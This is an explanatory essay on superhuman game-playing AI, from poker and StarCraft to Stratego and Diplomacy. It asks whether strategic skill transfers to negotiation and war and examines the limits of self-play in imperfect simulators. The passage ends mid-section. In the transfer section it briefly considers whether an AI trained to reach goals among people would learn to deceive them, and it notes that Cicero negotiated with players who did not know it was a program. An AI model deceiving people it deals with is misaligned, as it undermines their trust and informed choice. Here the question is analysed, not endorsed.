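# What superhuman game-playing AI implies for real-world strategy and risk

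## What game-playing AI has achieved and what transfer would mean

Game-playing AI is software that chooses moves in games such as chess, poker or StarCraft. Researchers have used games to measure progress in AI since the field began, because a game has fixed rules, a score and human champions to compare against. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In both games each player sees the whole board. Researchers then turned to games in which players hide cards or pieces, bluff, fight in real time or, in Diplomacy, negotiate alliances.

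The builders of these systems have long pointed out that people also bluff and bargain outside games. *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) reports that Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon University, who built the poker program Libratus, named business negotiation, cybersecurity, finance, pricing and military applications as areas full of hidden information. In September 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) suggested much the same uses for Ataraxos, a program that plays a board wargame. Some people who worry about AI conclude from the same matches that machines may come to outwit humans outside games too. Both the hopes and the fears concern strategic capability, the ability to get one's way when the outcome also depends on what other agents choose, and game scores alone don't establish either.

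### The basic terms, in one small betting game

Anna and Ben each put one chip in a pot. Anna draws a card, which is high or low with equal chance, and looks at it without showing Ben. She can then bet a second chip or decline. If she declines, she turns the card over and wins the pot if it is high, and Ben wins it if it is low. If she bets, Ben can fold or call by adding a second chip. If he folds, Anna wins the pot whatever her card is. If he calls, she turns the card over and the winner is determined as before.

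Ben does not see everything relevant to his decision, so this is a game of imperfect information. It is also zero-sum, since one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Suppose Anna bets only on high cards. Ben will notice and fold to every bet, and she breaks even, one chip up on high cards and one down on low ones. If she bets on everything, Ben calls every time and she breaks even again. She does best in between, betting on every high card and on one low card in three. One bet in four is then a bluff. Ben loses one chip if he folds to a bet, and if he calls his average result is

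¾ × (−2) + ¼ × (+2) = −1,

which is the same loss. Nothing he can do keeps Anna from earning a third of a chip per hand. Ben's best defence is to call two bets in three. A bluff then brings Anna an average of ⅓ × (+1) + ⅔ × (−2) = −1, exactly what she loses by giving up the low card without a bet. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. Anna's bluffing rate comes out of the arithmetic and requires no insight into Ben's character.

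Two terms help measure how far a player falls short of this. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. If Anna never bluffs, her opponent's best response is to fold whenever she bets. Exploitability is how much more than the value of the game an opponent who knows a fixed strategy could win against it. By never bluffing, Anna gives up the third of a chip per hand she could have won, and that amount is her strategy's exploitability.

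In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm explain that game programmers value equilibrium strategies because a player who follows one in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average to any opponent, provided the players take turns in the better seat. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players. Even if each player computes an equilibrium and follows their part of it, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium.

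If the casino now takes half a chip out of every pot in which Ben calls, Anna and Ben still compete for the pot but share an interest in avoiding calls, which makes this a mixed-motive game. At the new equilibrium, the casino collects almost a quarter of a chip per hand. The players could keep that money if Anna promised never to bet and Ben paid her for the promise. Any price between a sixth and two fifths of a chip per hand would leave both of them better off. But they would have to agree on the price, and Ben would have to trust Anna to keep her promise, and a perfect bluffing rate wouldn't help with either.

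Poker and Stratego are far too large to solve by hand. Their programs learn by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. One copy takes Anna's seat and another takes Ben's, and each shifts towards whatever has been winning chips. Without some correction, their strategies tend to cycle. If Anna's copy seldom bluffs, Ben's learns to fold. Anna's then starts bluffing all the time, so Ben's starts calling. The poker programs deal with this by using counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that averages the strategies from the whole training run. In two-player zero-sum games, the average approaches an equilibrium. The Stratego programs instead penalise each new strategy for straying too far from a reference strategy, which damps the swings.

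Many programs also use search, looking ahead through possible continuations when choosing a move. A chess program can assign a value to each position it might reach. This method doesn't work when cards are hidden, because the value of Anna's bet on a high card depends on how often she would have bet on a low one, and no continuation from the high card contains that information. Pluribus, the poker program that Brown and Sandholm describe, therefore works out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on the hand it has.

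### The main results

A system counts as superhuman here if it has beaten the best available human players over enough games that luck is an unlikely explanation. The poker margins are in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.

| System | Date | Game | Human opponents | Result | Level shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | January 2017 | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Four top professionals | +147 per hand over 120,000 hands | Superhuman |
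| Pluribus | July 2019 | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Thirteen professionals, five at a time | +48 per hand over 10,000 hands | Superhuman |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | StarCraft II | Players on the public ladder | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Top human level |
| DeepNash | April 2022 | Stratego | Ranked players on the Gravon site | 42 wins in 50 games, third place | Top human level |
| Cicero | November 2022 | Diplomacy | 82 players in an online league | Over twice the average human score in 40 games | Strong human level |
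| Ataraxos | Preprint November 2025, *Nature* September 2026 | Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | Superhuman |
| Generals.io agent | Preprint June 2026, match records to 20 September 2026 | Generals.io, one against one | The two highest-rated humans | 189–67 and 32–18 | Superhuman |

Some results from the 2017 to 2022 systems are better supported than others. Of the poker programs, Libratus had the longest test. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports its match against specialists in the two-player game. Pluribus won by less and over fewer hands, with a margin of 48 and a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, individual professionals each played against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 with a standard error of 15. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that Pluribus plays better than professionals. It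 is also the only program in the table with a superhuman result in a game with more than two players, although six-player poker is still zero-sum and leaves no room for deals.

Neither AlphaStar nor Cicero was shown to be superhuman, though writers often call them that too. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players, but a player at that level can still lose to the best. Before the final version appeared, Brown and Sandholm had remarked that StarCraft programs beat top humans at first, but that humans learned to beat them with practice. Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model (a general AI system trained on text) with a planning program, finished in the top tenth of players in a Diplomacy league who had played more than one game. That is a strong result against a mixed field, but Cicero never played a match against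 Diplomacy's champions. Diplomacy is the only game in the table in which players negotiate in words. Its seven players compete for a fixed prize, but any two can gain together at the expense of a third, so they have reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reasonably describes DeepNash's play as "human expert level", based on two weeks of ranked games.

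### Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a board and then moves them one at a time. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, and whoever captures the enemy flag wins. The hidden pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, while a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. The search methods that had worked in poker could not handle so many arrangements, so DeepNash played without search.

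Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, found a way to search anyway. Ataraxos first learned by self-play over 163 million finished games, with no human games to imitate. One neural network learned to lay out the pieces and another to move them. The penalty for erratic strategies started strong and weakened during training, while the learning steps got smaller.

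The researchers then trained a third network to guess hidden pieces, using positions from the program's own games, where the true identities were on record. They rewarded it for giving those identities a high probability. Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos draws many complete guesses about the enemy's pieces from this network. For each move under consideration, it plays the game forward up to 40 moves from those guesses, using its own move network for both sides, and averages its estimates of the resulting positions. It then slightly raises the probabilities of the moves that did well and picks a move at random using the adjusted probabilities. In the match, this took about 1.3 seconds per move, less than human players need.

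The opponent, Pim Niemeijer, has spent over 600 weeks as the world's top-ranked player and holds a record 15 Dutch titles. He and Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks. The researchers paid him a fee with a bonus for each win or draw, and told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had earlier advised the DeepNash team, considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Strong Stratego requires so much randomness that good players regularly beat better ones, and no top human has won by such a margin. At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos played 40 more games against attendees and won 38.

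Training took a week on 16 high-end graphics processors, plus four days on four of them for the guessing network, and cost a few thousand dollars in total. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the self-play run had about a five-hundredth of the computing cost of the DeepNash effort and used about a thirtieth of the games. Part of the saving came from a very fast simulator, a program that calculates the consequences of any action so that a system can practise in it. The dollar figure covers only training the finished design, not the years of research that led to it.

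### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online war game played on a grid in half-second turns. Players gather armies, see only the squares next to their own territory, and try to find and capture the enemy's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe training an agent in seven days on four graphics processors. It trained on no human games and was rewarded only for winning. Over two months on the public ladder, it ran on a laptop, came first in all ten weekly standings, and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games.

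It is still beatable. The player the community regards as the best ever won 67 of 256 games against it, about one in four. The 32–18 series against the other top human is short, so it is only modest evidence on its own. The ladder record is stronger evidence because it covers more than a thousand games against opponents of every style.

Fog of War chess, a variant in which much of the opponent's position is invisible, is another example alongside Stratego and Generals.io. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented Obscuro, the first superhuman program for the game. Hidden information alone no longer keeps machines from beating the best humans at a two-player game.

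### What "it transfers" can mean

Transfer means that skill at a game carries over to another task. People who say that a game result transfers may mean that the trained system would do well at other tasks, that the method used to produce it would work well for them, or only that people can learn something from the result about what other AI systems could do.

The claim about the trained system is the easiest to test, by giving the finished network a new task without changing it. Generals.io suits this test because the same rules also cover two-against-two games and free-for-alls with many players. Straka and colleagues trained and tested their agent only in duels and left the other formats to future work. A high win rate in a free-for-all, without retraining, would be evidence that the agent's skill is more general than its training. That result is doubtful, because two of the agent's inputs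 track the army and territory of a single opponent, and it has never had an ally or a reason to spare an enemy. The Ataraxos team did not count on this kind of transfer even within one game. They used separate networks to lay out the pieces and to move them because they saw these as "two unrelated tasks".

To show that a method transfers, researchers have to use it to train a new system in the new setting and compare that system with the best players or programs there. Sokota and colleagues did this, using the same techniques to build new programs for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side; Hanabi, a card game in which all players cooperate; and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game that sets one player against a team of two. The Barrage program won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions. It was the only one of the three to face top human players,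 although Zewe writes that the system outperformed them in other games. For the other two programs, the evidence is that they outperformed earlier programs. Straka's team provides some independent support, because it used two of the Ataraxos training techniques for a real-time game.

This is good evidence that the method carries over from game to game, both competitive and cooperative. The evidence does not yet extend to negotiation or war. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, and nobody has one for a peace conference. Spice reported that Carnegie Mellon licensed the Libratus technology to a company Sandholm founded to apply it more widely, but a licence is a sign of confidence and little evidence of performance.

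A lesson from a game can be applied elsewhere without reusing the network or algorithm. DeepNash learned to bluff at Stratego purely by playing itself, and Perolat and colleagues quote with approval a remark by John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". One possible lesson is that a general AI system trained to reach goals among people would also learn to deceive them. Confirming this would require testing whether a language model trained where deception is rewarded begins to deceive, and whether people believe it, which more Stratego games could not show. There would also have to be some reason to think that bluffing in a game and deceiving people have a common source. Anna could bluff by following a betting frequency written on a card, whereas a person who lies in a negotiation needs a story that fits what the listener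 already knows.

The claims rest on different evidence, so one can be false while another is true. The Stratego network cannot play Hanabi, but the method that produced it set a record in that game. Even if that method proved useless for diplomacy, a language model might still learn to negotiate well in another way.

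## How strategy games differ from real strategic competition

Whether skill at a game carries over to a negotiation or a war depends on how much the two have in common. Games have fixed rules, a list of legal moves, an agreed score, quick feedback, unlimited practice, equal starting positions, a fixed set of players and a definite end. Real strategic competition mostly lacks these features. Each feature spares the player some work that real competition requires, and a game result is no evidence of how well the player would do that work.

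### Rules and moves

Most game programs depend on the rules staying as they were in training. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) describes how OpenAI dealt with changes to Dota 2, a battle video game in which its team of programs, OpenAI Five, won 99.4% of its online games. Every time the game's developer added characters, items or maps, the researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the model, because retraining it from scratch would have cost too much. DeepMind had a similar problem when StarCraft's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's ranked games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers did not retrain the program and used only the four maps kept from the old set. In real competition, people often cannot choose to keep the old rules.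 A trade negotiator, for example, has to work under the current tariff law. Neither case tested whether a program would notice that the rules had changed and act sensibly before anyone could retrain it.

A game also comes with a complete list of what can happen. In the betting game of the previous section, Ben doesn't know which card Anna holds, but he knows that it is high or low and that she will either bet or decline. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, called such a situation a small world. His theory assumes that the list of possible events is complete, an assumption that Savage himself called "preposterous", according to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012). Binmore's *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007) distinguishes small worlds from large ones with two proverbs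 that Savage used. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large world you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them.

*Decision Flexibility* (2013) illustrates the difference with a bet on a coin toss. Whether the coin will land heads or tails is a small-world question, which a clairvoyant could answer. But to learn that the opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air, the bettor would need a psychic who could answer the open question of whether anything strange will happen. Generals and diplomats can lose because of such events, which never occur in the games a poker program plays.

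In real strategic competition, some of the most important moves change the game itself. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up options, as long as the other side knows. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its threat to fight becomes believable. A government whose legislature has forbidden further concessions can hold out for terms that a freer government could not get.

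The version of Anna and Ben's game in which the casino takes half a chip from every called pot shows what such a commitment can be worth. At equilibrium, Anna earns a sixth of a chip per hand, Ben loses two fifths, and the casino keeps the difference. Suppose Anna hands her betting over to a sealed machine that Ben has inspected. It bets on every high card and on slightly fewer than two low cards in five. Calling now costs Ben a little more on average than folding, so he folds to every bet and the casino collects nothing. Anna's average rises to almost

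½ × (+1) + ½ × [⅖ × (+1) + ⅗ × (−1)] = ⅖ of a chip.

Anna needs the machine because Ben would otherwise expect her to bluff more once he started folding. Such a machine would gain her nothing in the original game, which has no casino, or in two-player zero-sum games in general, where programs have their strongest results. Neither version of the rules lists the machine as a legal move, so Anna has to think of it, build it and convince Ben that it is real. Diplomacy comes closer to testing whether a player can do this, since players can make threats and promises, but its rules make every agreement non-binding.

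Moves in a game work as described. A StarCraft unit goes where the player sends it. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* (1832), used the word "friction" for the small difficulties that accumulate and separate real war from war on paper. In war, orders arrive late, officers misread them, and exhausted troops do half of what the plan requires. A program whose units always obey gets no practice in leaving slack in a plan or checking whether anyone carried it out.

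### Scores, feedback and practice

Games score outcomes by a fixed formula, but trade negotiations have none. AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In Cicero's games of Diplomacy, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of key territories, called supply centres, they held at the end, so a player with ten scored four times as much as a player with five. In a trade negotiation, farmers, carmakers and consumers want different things from the same treaty, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each group. A negotiator may also have to find out what the other government wants, whereas a poker player knows that the opponent wants chips, even without seeing their cards.

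Aims can also change during a conflict. In 1950, United Nations forces went into Korea to repel the North's invasion, then tried to unify the peninsula. After China intervened, the war ended with the front line close to the original border. Games with an agreed score don't test the ability to choose a goal or to recognise when to give one up.

Game players get quick, accurate feedback on their results. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when it is poor, misleading or missing. They describe a New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid fever early. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid. His predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the disease, so experience made him more confident in a method that was killing people.

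Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they learned. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the rejected ones would have performed, so the manager can't tell from experience whether the test works. Similarly, a government that issues a deterrent threat and then sees no attack doesn't know whether one would have come without the threat. A poker program in self-play, however, can calculate what it would have won by calling instead of folding, and counterfactual regret minimization is built on that comparison.

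Larger samples may not help if the two settings differ systematically. For example, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a version of Diplomacy without conversation, a self-play method that was superhuman with only two players did poorly among several humans, whose norms it had never learned.

Programs can also practise far more than any strategist. Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up* (2017) reports that Libratus played trillions of hands against itself. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind said in an online question session that the longest-trained agent in AlphaStar's first version had 200 years of practice, or about 10 million games. A program's weaknesses can even be corrected during a match. Scharre recounts that when professionals found situations Libratus handled badly, its researchers ran calculations on those situations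 overnight. A country that discovers a gap in its defences during an invasion may not have time to fix it. Game records therefore provide little evidence about learning from a few cases, or about caution when a mistake cannot be undone.

### Starting positions, players and time

In the computer games Scharre discusses, the AI and human players have the same units and resources. This makes the games good experiments, because any advantage must come from how each side plays. But much of strategy outside games consists of judging relative strength, building it in advance and avoiding contests one would lose. Matches between sides with equal resources cannot show how far skill makes up for having fewer.

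The players in a strategy game are also fixed from the start, while new parties can enter a real conflict. China's entry into the Korean War overturned a campaign that the United Nations side had nearly won. In a trade dispute, a third country may offer one side a better deal, or a parliament may reject an agreement its country's negotiators signed. A good strategist brings in helpful newcomers, keeps out harmful ones and finds the divisions inside an opposing government. Cicero had to win allies in Diplomacy, but only from among the six other players who were there from the first turn.

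Finally, what happens in a game usually has no consequences after it ends. A player who betrays an ally on the last turn of an anonymous game loses nothing by it. Among people who know each other, betrayal can have serious consequences even in Diplomacy. *Human level full press Diplomacy* gives a first-hand account of two face-to-face games, each lasting at least six hours, and says the second caused distrust outside the game. States have dealt with each other before and will do so again, so they have to weigh today's gain against their reputation, an ability that one-off matches don't test.

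The table compares five cases. Its entries for games describe the forms that the programs played.

| | Poker | StarCraft II | Diplomacy | Trade negotiation | Military campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | Fixed between updates | Fixed | Partly up for negotiation | Laws of war, which some sides break |
| Moves | Fold, call or raise | About 10²⁶ choices per step, all defined | Defined orders, free conversation | Open-ended | Open-ended, and orders can fail |
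| Score | Chips | Win, draw or loss | Formula based on supply centres | Disputed within each side, partly hidden from the other | Political aims that can change |
| Feedback | Within minutes | After about ten minutes | After about two hours | Over years, mixed with other causes | Fast for battles, slow for the war's purpose |
| Practice | Trillions of hands | Millions of games | Plentiful in self-play, scarce with people | Past cases and rehearsals | Past wars and exercises |
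| Starting positions | Even once seats rotate | Balanced | Different but roughly balanced | Unequal | Unequal |
| Players | Fixed | Two | Seven | Outsiders can intervene | Allies and neutrals can join or leave |
| Past and future | Little beyond the match | None between anonymous players | None between anonymous players | Earlier and later deals | Earlier wars and the peace that follows |

### How the terms of a match can favour the machine

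In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, five games to none. The program could see the whole map at once, except for what the game hides from every player, while a human has to move the camera to see more than one screenful. DeepMind had limited the program's speed, and in the second game it averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units to little effect, while AlphaStar's came in battle.

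Korzekwa found that human StarCraft professionals playing each other usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute during combat, measured over five seconds. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concludes that it probably won through speed, but thinks the matter is harder to settle than many critics assumed. A former semi-professional player who commented on the article argued that the whole dispute was misguided because skill at the game is the ability to work out the right actions very fast. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version that had to move a camera, but that version had received only half as much training, so the camera may not fully explain the loss.

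For the ranked games later that year, DeepMind required AlphaStar to use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), one of these actions can register as three on the game's own counter, so the cap still allowed bursts of almost 800 actions a minute by that counter. AlphaStar's measured peaks were well below those of humans, although Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* points out that humans waste many actions by repeating commands.

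Vinyals and colleagues also varied the cap on AlphaStar's speed in a simplified version of the training. A lower cap made the program much weaker, so speed was part of its strength, but a higher cap also made it somewhat weaker. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with DeepMind and co-authored the paper, called the new version's play "very fair". MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses.

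Opponents had little chance to exploit AlphaStar's weaknesses because it played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how well the program would do against people who played it repeatedly to find its flaws. They had stopped an earlier round of games after 50 because the program's anonymity was compromised. Ataraxos faced a harder test in this respect, since Pim Niemeijer knew he was playing a program.

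When an AI wins a strategy game by clicking faster than its human opponent, the win is weak evidence of strategic judgement. That speed may still be very useful for military purposes, and Scharre observes that armies would welcome the same speed and precision that players call unfair.

Cicero, too, played anonymously, and its games were short. Players had five minutes per turn, according to Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022). In that time, a human had to decide on moves and negotiate with up to six others, which left less than a minute for each. A program can write to all six without tiring or losing track of a conversation. Meta reports that Cicero sent about 130 messages per game. The games ran for at most eight game years, with two rounds of talks per year, so Cicero sent each player only one or two messages per round.

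Short exchanges also give people little time to ask awkward questions. Bakhtin and colleagues write that when an agent sends an inaccurate message, humans may ask it to explain, and the explanation can lead to further mistakes. That weakness would matter more in slower games, which would also let humans think harder about their moves but give Cicero more time to plan. All 40 games used the fast format, so we cannot tell from them how much that format helped Cicero.

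According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the researchers did not tell players which games included an AI agent, partly because players might have treated it differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it, though they often failed. Concealment was a reasonable way to compare Cicero's skill with a human's, but it also removed a problem that a machine negotiator might face outside the game, where other parties could know what it is and join forces against it. The result leaves open how well Cicero would have done if all six opponents had known it was an AI.

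### The reply from game researchers

Tuomas Sandholm told Axios that the debate over how far games help AI in the human world is "a misguided question", and that for planning against adversaries games are "not only important they are necessary". He runs two companies that apply such methods to business, finance and defence, so he has an interest in the answer, but there is a good argument for his view. Records of past behaviour cannot settle whether a plan will work against an adversary, because the adversary will respond to the plan. For example, a year of poker hands in which an opponent folded to every bet would not show a player what happens once the opponent starts calling. To find out, someone has to describe what each side can do, knows and wants, and then work out how the two would respond to each other. That description is a game in the mathematical sense, whether it is of poker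 or a blockade.

Many of the differences are matters of degree. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) defines a small world as one whose complexity is small relative to the decision-maker's cognitive ability, so a problem that is a big world for a person may be a small one for a machine. Stratego was too big for search programs until Ataraxos. Hogarth and colleagues likewise say that environments can be more or less kind.

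The games that AI can play well have also become less tidy since chess in 1997. They now include games with hidden information, and Diplomacy, in which players talk freely and may lie to each other.

The reply works well for several of the eight differences. Designers could give one side fewer pieces, let new players join halfway, or have the same named players play each other every week for a year, and measure how well a program plays. They could also tell everyone which player is the machine. Changing the rules is just as easy. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake told Axios that many top systems would be "completely thrown" by a new rule or board size without a chance to retrain. That is a serious objection to the specialised programs of the time, but it applies less clearly to a language model that can read the new rules.

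The incomplete list of moves and events is harder to deal with. More computing power helps a program search a long list, but it doesn't add events that the list left out, such as the opponent having a heart attack. The ratio of N to M is defined only after someone has specified the world. Sandholm's argument has the same limit, since a program can solve a game perfectly as specified and still miss whatever its designers forgot to include. Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for AI gave Axios an everyday example, in which a machine may see a person do something it has never seen before and have to use common sense to work out what the person is trying to achieve.

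Even in harder games, someone has to choose how to score the outcome. A designer can give a trade game several conflicting goals, but a program that plays it well is still following the designer's judgment of how much each goal is worth. Real strategy is also harder to practice, because nobody can replay a real negotiation or campaign millions of times. A simulator could substitute only if its governments and armies responded as real ones do.

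## Self-play without a faithful simulator of the world

Most of the programs described so far learned by self-play, under exactly the same rules as the real games. A program can practise negotiation or war only in an approximate simulation, and it may learn habits that work only there. Researchers have tried several kinds of simulation and have found human behaviour the hardest part to simulate.

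### What self-play uses and produces

In self-play, two copies of a program play a game in the simulator, and a fixed rule scores the result, for example +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The learning algorithm compares the result with what the program had predicted at each position. It makes moves that turned out better than predicted a little more likely and the others a little less likely, and the updated program then plays itself again. Enough repetitions produce a strategy and usually an estimate of who is winning.

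Self-play uses a great many games. Ataraxos finished 163 million games, totaling 208 billion steps, and Sokota and colleagues designed their simulator to make about 10 million board updates a second. Straka and colleagues built a Generals.io simulator that runs 42.8 million frames (single turns of one game) a second on one graphics processor. By comparison, 163 million one-hour negotiations, held one after another, would take more than 18,000 years.

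The simulator must also be accurate. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 games from the public site in their simulator, and the simulated board matched the real one on every cell of every turn. A simulator of trade negotiations cannot be checked against transcripts in the same way, because the other side's replies do not follow from rules.

Finally, a simulator can start a game from any position. A Generals.io program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general, so at first it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the two generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance as the program improved. Ataraxos also relies on being able to start from any position when it plays out 1,000 trial continuations before each move.

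### How a wrong simulator spoils a strategy

A simulator's small errors add up over a long game. Suppose it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never correct themselves. The chance that it is still right after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The Generals.io agent's practice games lasted about 730 turns on average. In games of that length, a simulator that is right 99.9% of the time would still make at least one mistake more than half the time.

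A learned model's errors can shrink or grow as it predicts further ahead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates their growth to how much each step enlarges the errors already present. A model of a marble rolling into a bowl can misjudge where the marble started and still predict correctly where it stops. But if each step enlarges an error by 10%, the error grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. Accuracy over one step is therefore a poor guide to accuracy over many. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task. Over the longer distance tested, planning with either of the two versions that had the best one-step predictions worked worse than taking random actions.

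A second problem arises even when a simulator's errors average out to zero. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 0, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 3.2. For a million plans the figure is about 4.9, so searching more plans raises the estimate without improving the chosen plan. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In the paper's own example, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, the best-looking of three options worth 0 appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

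This does little harm when the plans differ by much more than the simulator's errors, because the plan that looks best will then usually be a good one. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this condition holds for planners that control simulated robots. On one set of robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured how well the planner's score separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.94 when they computed the score from real outcomes and 0.54 when they computed it from the model's predictions. Averaging the 30 most similar recorded demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model pick among demonstrations solved at most 87.

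*SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, adds that the overrated plans are typically ones the model's data do not cover. This is a problem for strategy, where a plan may be attractive because nobody has tried it before.

A wrong reward does similar damage. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested a planner that rated plans with a scorer learned from human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true results on every task but one, while with a perfect scorer it mostly preserved or improved them. The usual checks gave little warning. One scorer was 88% accurate on held-out examples, but its ratings of the plans the planner considered had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. Self-play is a very long search of the same kind, so it is likely to find any errors in its simulator or reward.

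### Models learned from data

If nobody can write down the rules, a program can try to learn them from experience. The best-known example is MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2020 in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. MuZero learned to predict only what planning needs, namely the reward, the likely next moves and the eventual winner, rather than the whole board. It matched the superhuman play of an earlier DeepMind program that planned with the actual rules. MuZero could plan without those rules, but it still had to practise in the real game, which corrected its model over millions of games.

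Recent learned simulators, usually called world models, predict what a camera or a robot's sensors will register next. Researchers have found ways to slow the growth of errors:

- *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second model that predicts in longer jumps and so needs fewer steps. Its test on robot data looked up to two seconds ahead, and the ordinary model was more accurate for the first second.
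- *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found that one standard kind of network layer strongly suppressed even the worst errors.
- *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the use of many short predictions in place of one long one.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several of these remedies help but none eliminates the problem. Most of the progress has been in predicting how objects, such as a robot arm, move over short periods, which would not help a program predict how a parliament will receive a treaty.

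### Rules written as code

Language models can also write a simulator when a description of the rules exists. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five matches, and asked it to write a simulator in Python. They checked the code against the recorded moves and had the model correct any errors. An ordinary search program then used the simulator to choose moves. This program beat or matched Gemini playing directly in nine of ten games, including several that the researchers had invented so that no published code could help.

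The method failed on gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring phase. After 500 calls to the language model, the code still predicted fewer than 80% of test moves correctly. Stronger models will probably write better code. People can also read and test code in ways they can't with a neural network. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes the drawback that each environment needs its own program.

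A more basic problem is that the description may omit a rule. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small war game with a tie-break rule that decided 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A simulator without the rule scored perfectly when checked on random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions the planner considered. Yet the planner using it won only 40% of its games against the same planner with the full rules, compared with about 50% expected in an even match.

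If such a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, a check of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For a rule that comes up in 2.5% of games, 40 games miss it about 36% of the time. For one that comes up once in 10,000 games, even 1,000 games miss it 90% of the time. More examples did not repair the code, because the GPT-5.4 models that Aguilar Martín tested translated the rules they received and did not infer the missing one, and for many real conflicts nobody has a complete set of rules to translate. He also built a second game with a similar hidden error, and adding one game by a skilled player to 1,999 random ones exposed it.

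### Language models in place of people

Unlike a marble, a person may respond to being exploited by taking offence, seeing through a bluff or walking away, and people differ in when they do so. Even a simple mistake about them can spoil a strategy. Suppose Anna, from the betting game, practises against a simulated Ben who folds to half of all bets. She loses half a chip on average when she bluffs with a low card and a full chip when she gives it up, so she learns to bluff on every low card. Against the simulated Ben, she earns half a chip per hand. If the real Ben calls every bet, she earns nothing, although her equilibrium strategy would have earned her a third of a chip per hand.

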